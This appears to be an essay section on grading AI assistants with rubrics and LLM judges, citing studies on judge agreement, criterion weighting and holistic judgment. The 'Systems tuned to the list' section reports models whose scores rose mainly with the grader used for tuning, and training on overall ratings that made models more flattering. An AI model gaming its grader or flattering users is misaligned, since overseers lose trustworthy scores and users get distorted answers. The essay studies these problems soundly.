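An evaluator who has chosen a list of criteria can send them to the judge all in one request or each separately. Separate requests should keep the judge's impression of one quality from affecting its marks for another, a problem that earlier studies of LLM judges seemed to show. Rao and Callison-Burch tested both methods with the same three LLM judges. The table shows how much more often a judge matched the human labels when it saw the whole list.

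| Judge | All nine sets | Without the learner essays | Cost of separate requests, relative to one |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | +1.5 points | −0.5 points | 1.8 times |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | +1.4 points | −0.7 points | 1.8 times |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | +0.3 points | +1.2 points | 1.2 times |

Separate requests did not improve accuracy overall. Luna and Gemini did slightly better with the whole list, but only because of one set of 258 essays by language learners. Without that set, none of the three differences is distinguishable from zero. The direction of the difference varied by set. With the whole list, Luna's accuracy rose from 14 to 20 percent on the essays but fell by 5 percentage points on answers to general questions.

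The judges changed their verdicts on 12 to 24 percent of the criteria when they saw the whole list. Much of that was randomness, since repeating the same request for a tenth of the responses changed 7 to 14 percent of the verdicts. Both versions produced a separate verdict on every criterion, so the experiment only compares ways of presenting a list and doesn't test whether to use one.

Criteria that depend on each other are a reason to show a grader the whole list. In *Autorubric*, a grading framework by the same two researchers, Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) had Gemini 3 Flash grade answers to a chemistry exam one criterion at a time. One question gave about two points for fully explaining a relationship and one point for partly explaining it, and the human graders treated these as alternatives. The model agreed with them on the partial explanation for only 5 of 32 students. It usually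 disagreed by giving credit where they hadn't, probably because a student who explains something fully has also explained part of it.

### Yes/no questions and scales

Yes/no questions look more reliable than scales if we count only exact matches. Rao and Callison-Burch also tested Gemini 3 Flash on 100 synthetic chatbot conversations with reference labels. The model matched the label for factual accuracy, the only yes/no criterion, in 87 percent of cases. On four graded criteria, including helpfulness, it matched the label exactly in 38 to 58 percent of cases and came within one step in 85 to 93 percent.

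But random guessing gets half of yes/no questions right and only a quarter of questions with four levels. After a correction for chance, naturalness, one of the scales, scored 0.72, and factual accuracy, the yes/no criterion, scored 0.64. Even these figures aren't quite comparable, because the correction for scales gives credit for near misses. Because there was only one yes/no criterion, nobody can tell whether its format or its subject made it easier.

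Human graders don't always agree more on yes/no questions than on rating scales. *Rubric-Based AES with LLM Ensembles* (Baumartz, Mehler and colleagues, 2026) reports agreement between trained raters on 631 German students' answers, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. In a task about nudging people to save energy, agreement was 0.04 on whether an answer reached a clear conclusion, a yes/no question, and 0.30 on coherence, which was rated on a four-point scale. In a task about a pilots' strike, agreement was higher on coherence (0.64) than on any of the yes/no questions.

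In all four economics tasks in that study, the raters agreed on the average of the criteria at least as well as on any single criterion. Averaging partly cancels out random errors, though not errors that all the raters share. An evaluator can therefore have some confidence in the average while doubting the score on a particular criterion, and shouldn't rely on one rater's marks to tell a developer that its assistant "never reaches a conclusion".

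### Agreement on the criteria that matter most

A weighted total would be safer if judges agreed most on the most important criteria. Rao and Callison-Burch checked this with 931 yes/no criteria for research reports, each of which experts had given 1, 2 or 3 points. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash graded reports from three AI systems on every criterion.

| Points | Pairs of verdicts | Same verdict | Agreement corrected for chance |
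|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (nice to have) | 990 | 74.2% | 0.48 |
| 2 (supporting) | 1,422 | 80.9% | 0.57 |
| 3 (core finding) | 381 | 80.8% | 0.53 |

The judges agreed least on the minor criteria, and no more on the core findings than on the supporting ones. They disagreed on 21.5 percent of all criteria, and those criteria carried about 20 percent of the available points, so the weights did little to reduce the effect of the disagreements. For the highest-scoring system, the judges' agreement on core findings was only 0.31.

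The two judges also differed in strictness. In three quarters of their disagreements, Gemini 3 Flash marked a criterion as met and Claude Sonnet 4.5 marked it as unmet. OpenAI's system scored 0.62 with Claude as the judge and 0.77 with Gemini. The 0.15 difference is about twice the 0.07 gap between the top two systems when Claude graded them. Both judges ranked the systems in the same order, but a reader who saw "0.692" and "0.620" in a table could easily think the measurement was much more precise than it was. An evaluator should publish the range across judges next to the total.

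### Weighting criteria by certainty

Many AI rubrics give every criterion the same weight. Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Judgments Lack Uncertainty*, instead gave less weight to criteria on which the judge seemed unsure. They asked each yes/no question in six wordings. If the answer changed, they reduced the criterion's weight by an amount calibrated on about 2,000 labeled examples. They then checked how often the weighted score picked the response that people preferred.

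| Benchmark | DeepSeek V4 Pro: equal → adjusted | Qwen 3.8 Max: equal → adjusted | GLM 5.3: equal → adjusted |
|---|---|---|---|
| RubricBench | 78.0% → 80.2% | 79.1% → 81.9% | 80.3% → 81.8% |
| ResearchQA | 63.3% → 69.8% | 60.9% → 69.2% | 63.0% → 68.0% |
| RM-Bench | 72.9% → 79.2% | 74.4% → 78.6% | 73.1% → 75.7% |
| RewardBench | 76.6% → 81.0% | 78.2% → 81.0% | 76.0% → 78.8% |
| RewardBench 2 | 62.5% → 75.9% | 67.9% → 72.1% | 73.0% → 76.9% |

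Adjusted weights helped in all 15 cases, by 1.5 to 13.4 percentage points. Some of the gain may come from breaking ties, because equal weights on a short list of yes/no questions often give two responses the same score, and a tie earned half credit. The comparison uses people's preferences as the standard, so it can't show that either set of weights is ethically better.

On RubricBench, replacing human-written criteria with ones written by a language model had a much larger effect. With equal weights, accuracy fell from 78.0 to 50.1 percent for DeepSeek, from 79.1 to 53.8 for Qwen and from 80.3 to 55.8 for GLM, where chance is 50 percent. On ResearchQA the drop was only 3 to 8 points. The choice of criteria can therefore matter more than their weights, which is consistent with Dawes's work.

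A hospital shouldn't weight criteria by how certain judges are when scoring them. Judges find format easier to check than tone, so such weights would count a missing heading more than a cruel refusal. The hospital can instead keep the stakeholders' weights and reflect the judges' doubt in the scores, as a grader does when she reports probabilities.

### Systems tuned to the list

Developers can use a published list of criteria to improve a system, but they can also end up with one that is good mainly at satisfying the list. Rao and Callison-Burch gave a small model, Llama 3.1 8B, a one-line instruction for reviewing scientific papers and graded its reviews of ten papers against ten criteria. Another model then rewrote the instruction to address the criteria the reviews had failed.

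| Instruction | Graded by Gemini 3 Flash | Graded by GPT-5.4-mini |
|---|---|---|
| One vague line | 0.47 | 0.58 |
| Rewritten to address failed criteria | 0.85 | 0.74 |
| Written by experts | 0.82 | 0.78 |

The rewritten instruction did much better than the vague one with both graders, so the improvement was partly real. But the gain was 0.38 with the grader that had guided the rewriting and 0.16 with the other, and the expert instruction scored slightly higher with the second grader. The differences between the graders are only suggestive, because the second column comes from a fresh set of reviews and there were only ten papers.

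In another experiment, Rao and Callison-Burch trained a small Qwen model with its rubric score as the reward. The score on 81 test prompts rose from 0.756 to 0.795 at the best of ten checkpoints. With a different judge and new responses, the gain was 0.023, which is too small to distinguish from chance. Style, phrasing and format improved most, while some criteria about content and facts stayed unmet. The responses also became a third shorter, so the model hadn't simply learned to pad its answers to meet more criteria.

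Holistic ratings don't prevent this problem. In *PRISM-X*, training on overall ratings made the models more flattering, although nobody had listed flattery as a goal. With a list of criteria, outsiders can at least see what a developer may have trained for. An evaluator can keep some test cases and criteria private and use a different grader from the one that guided the training.

### Locating disagreements and correcting scores

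When a list of marks produces a surprising result, an evaluator can look for the cause. The two judges of research reports disagreed on 28 percent of the criteria that asked for critical analysis, but on only about 15 percent of those that asked for enumeration or depth. Rao and Callison-Burch sorted the criteria by keywords, so the categories are rough, but an evaluator can use them to decide which definitions to improve first.

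Separate marks can also expose overall judgments that don't match the marks for individual criteria. In the chemistry data, human graders gave full marks to 15 answers to one question, but 13 of those answers had every individual criterion marked false. The graders evidently recognized a good answer and skipped the list. The students got the right result, but anyone who trained or tested an automatic grader on the individual marks would have treated 13 excellent answers as meeting none of the criteria.

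Knowing which of two values a system favored doesn't tell us how well it served either one. *Agent-ValueBench* (Dong, Feng and colleagues, 2026) therefore scores AI agents on both sides of a conflict in 4,335 tasks. Two agents might both favor loyalty over privacy by one point, even though one made some effort to protect privacy and the other ignored it. Separate scores would show this difference, which would probably matter to a hospital.

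Separate scores also let the hospital change its weights without another test, whereas a panel that gave only overall ratings would have to reread the answers. But the hospital can reweight only the attributes that somebody measured. If its new concern is whether refusals are kind, and nobody scored that, it has to reread the transcripts.

### Leaving the overall judgment until last

The hospital can use both methods, but the order matters. In *A Structured Approach to Strategic Decisions*, Kahneman, Lovallo and Sibony (2019) recommend choosing a few separate assessments in advance, scoring each independently on the evidence, and discussing the decision as a whole only after all the scores are in. They worry that people who form an overall impression early will let it influence how they interpret everything else.

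The idea goes back to Daniel Kahneman's work for the Israeli army in the 1950s. Interviewers had been forming general impressions of recruits, which predicted almost nothing about their later performance. Kahneman had the interviewers ask factual questions about six traits and score each trait before moving to the next. When they complained that he was turning them into robots, he let them finish by closing their eyes, imagining the recruit as a soldier and giving one overall score. In *Thinking, Fast and Slow* (2011), he reports that the sum of the six scores predicted performance much better than the old interviews had, and that the final overall score did just as well.

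This suggests that intuition can be useful after a disciplined look at the parts. But the evidence is a comparison with earlier practice, not a randomized experiment, and Kahneman described the progress only as going from "completely useless" to "moderately useful". Research on job interviews supports structure more generally. Sackett, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Revisiting Meta-Analytic Estimates of Validity in Personnel Selection*, estimate a correlation with job performance of 0.42 for structured interviews and 0.19 for unstructured ones. Structured interviews also ask every applicant the same questions, so the difference can't be attributed to scoring alone.

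None of these studies tested a delayed overall judgment on an ethical question, but the hospital could adapt the procedure at little cost. Testers would score the assistants on each attribute. Panel members would then read those scores and a sample of the conversations, and each would privately rank the assistants before seeing the weighted totals. If a member's ranking differs from the calculated one, she has to say why, and what happens next depends on her reason:

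| Reason for the departure | Response |
|---|---|
| "A's refusals are contemptuous." | Add the missing attribute and score every assistant on it. |
| "Errors matter more in an assistant that people believe." | Change the attributes or the formula. |
| "The tester marked this harmless answer as harmful." | Regrade the answer, and similar ones for the other assistants. |
| "Refusals matter more than we said." | Change the weight openly and recalculate. |
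| "I just prefer C." | Keep the calculated ranking and record the objection. |

The last row is debatable, because people sometimes notice a real fault before they can describe it. If several members independently prefer C and none can say why, the panel should read more conversations before deciding. The hospital should also record each decision to overrule the total and check it later where it can. For example, if members overruled the total because they expected nurses to abandon A, the hospital can find out whether nurses who tried A abandoned it.

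Another option is to treat the panel's overall rating as one more attribute and limit its weight. People can be good at noticing things even when they are poor at combining them, and a 1966 review by the psychologist Jack Sawyer found that predictions did best when a formula combined human impressions with other data. Suppose the administrator gives the panel's rating a weight of 0.1 and reduces her other weights in proportion. A leads C by 0.60 to 0.57 on the measured attributes, so C wins only if the panel rates it more than 0.27 higher than A on a scale from 0 to 1. But the panel has already seen the refusals and harmful answers, so including its rating partly counts them twice.

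A second LLM is unlikely to be an adequate final judge. Rao and Callison-Burch tried sending a cheap classifier's least confident verdicts to a language model. On most of the nine sets, this matched the best LLM judge for less than half the cost. But it never beat the best single judge by more than 2.7 points, even when they chose the cutoff after seeing the answers. Taking the median verdict of several judges didn't reliably beat the best one either. The final reader should be someone likely to make different mistakes from an LLM, such as a nurse who will work with the assistant.
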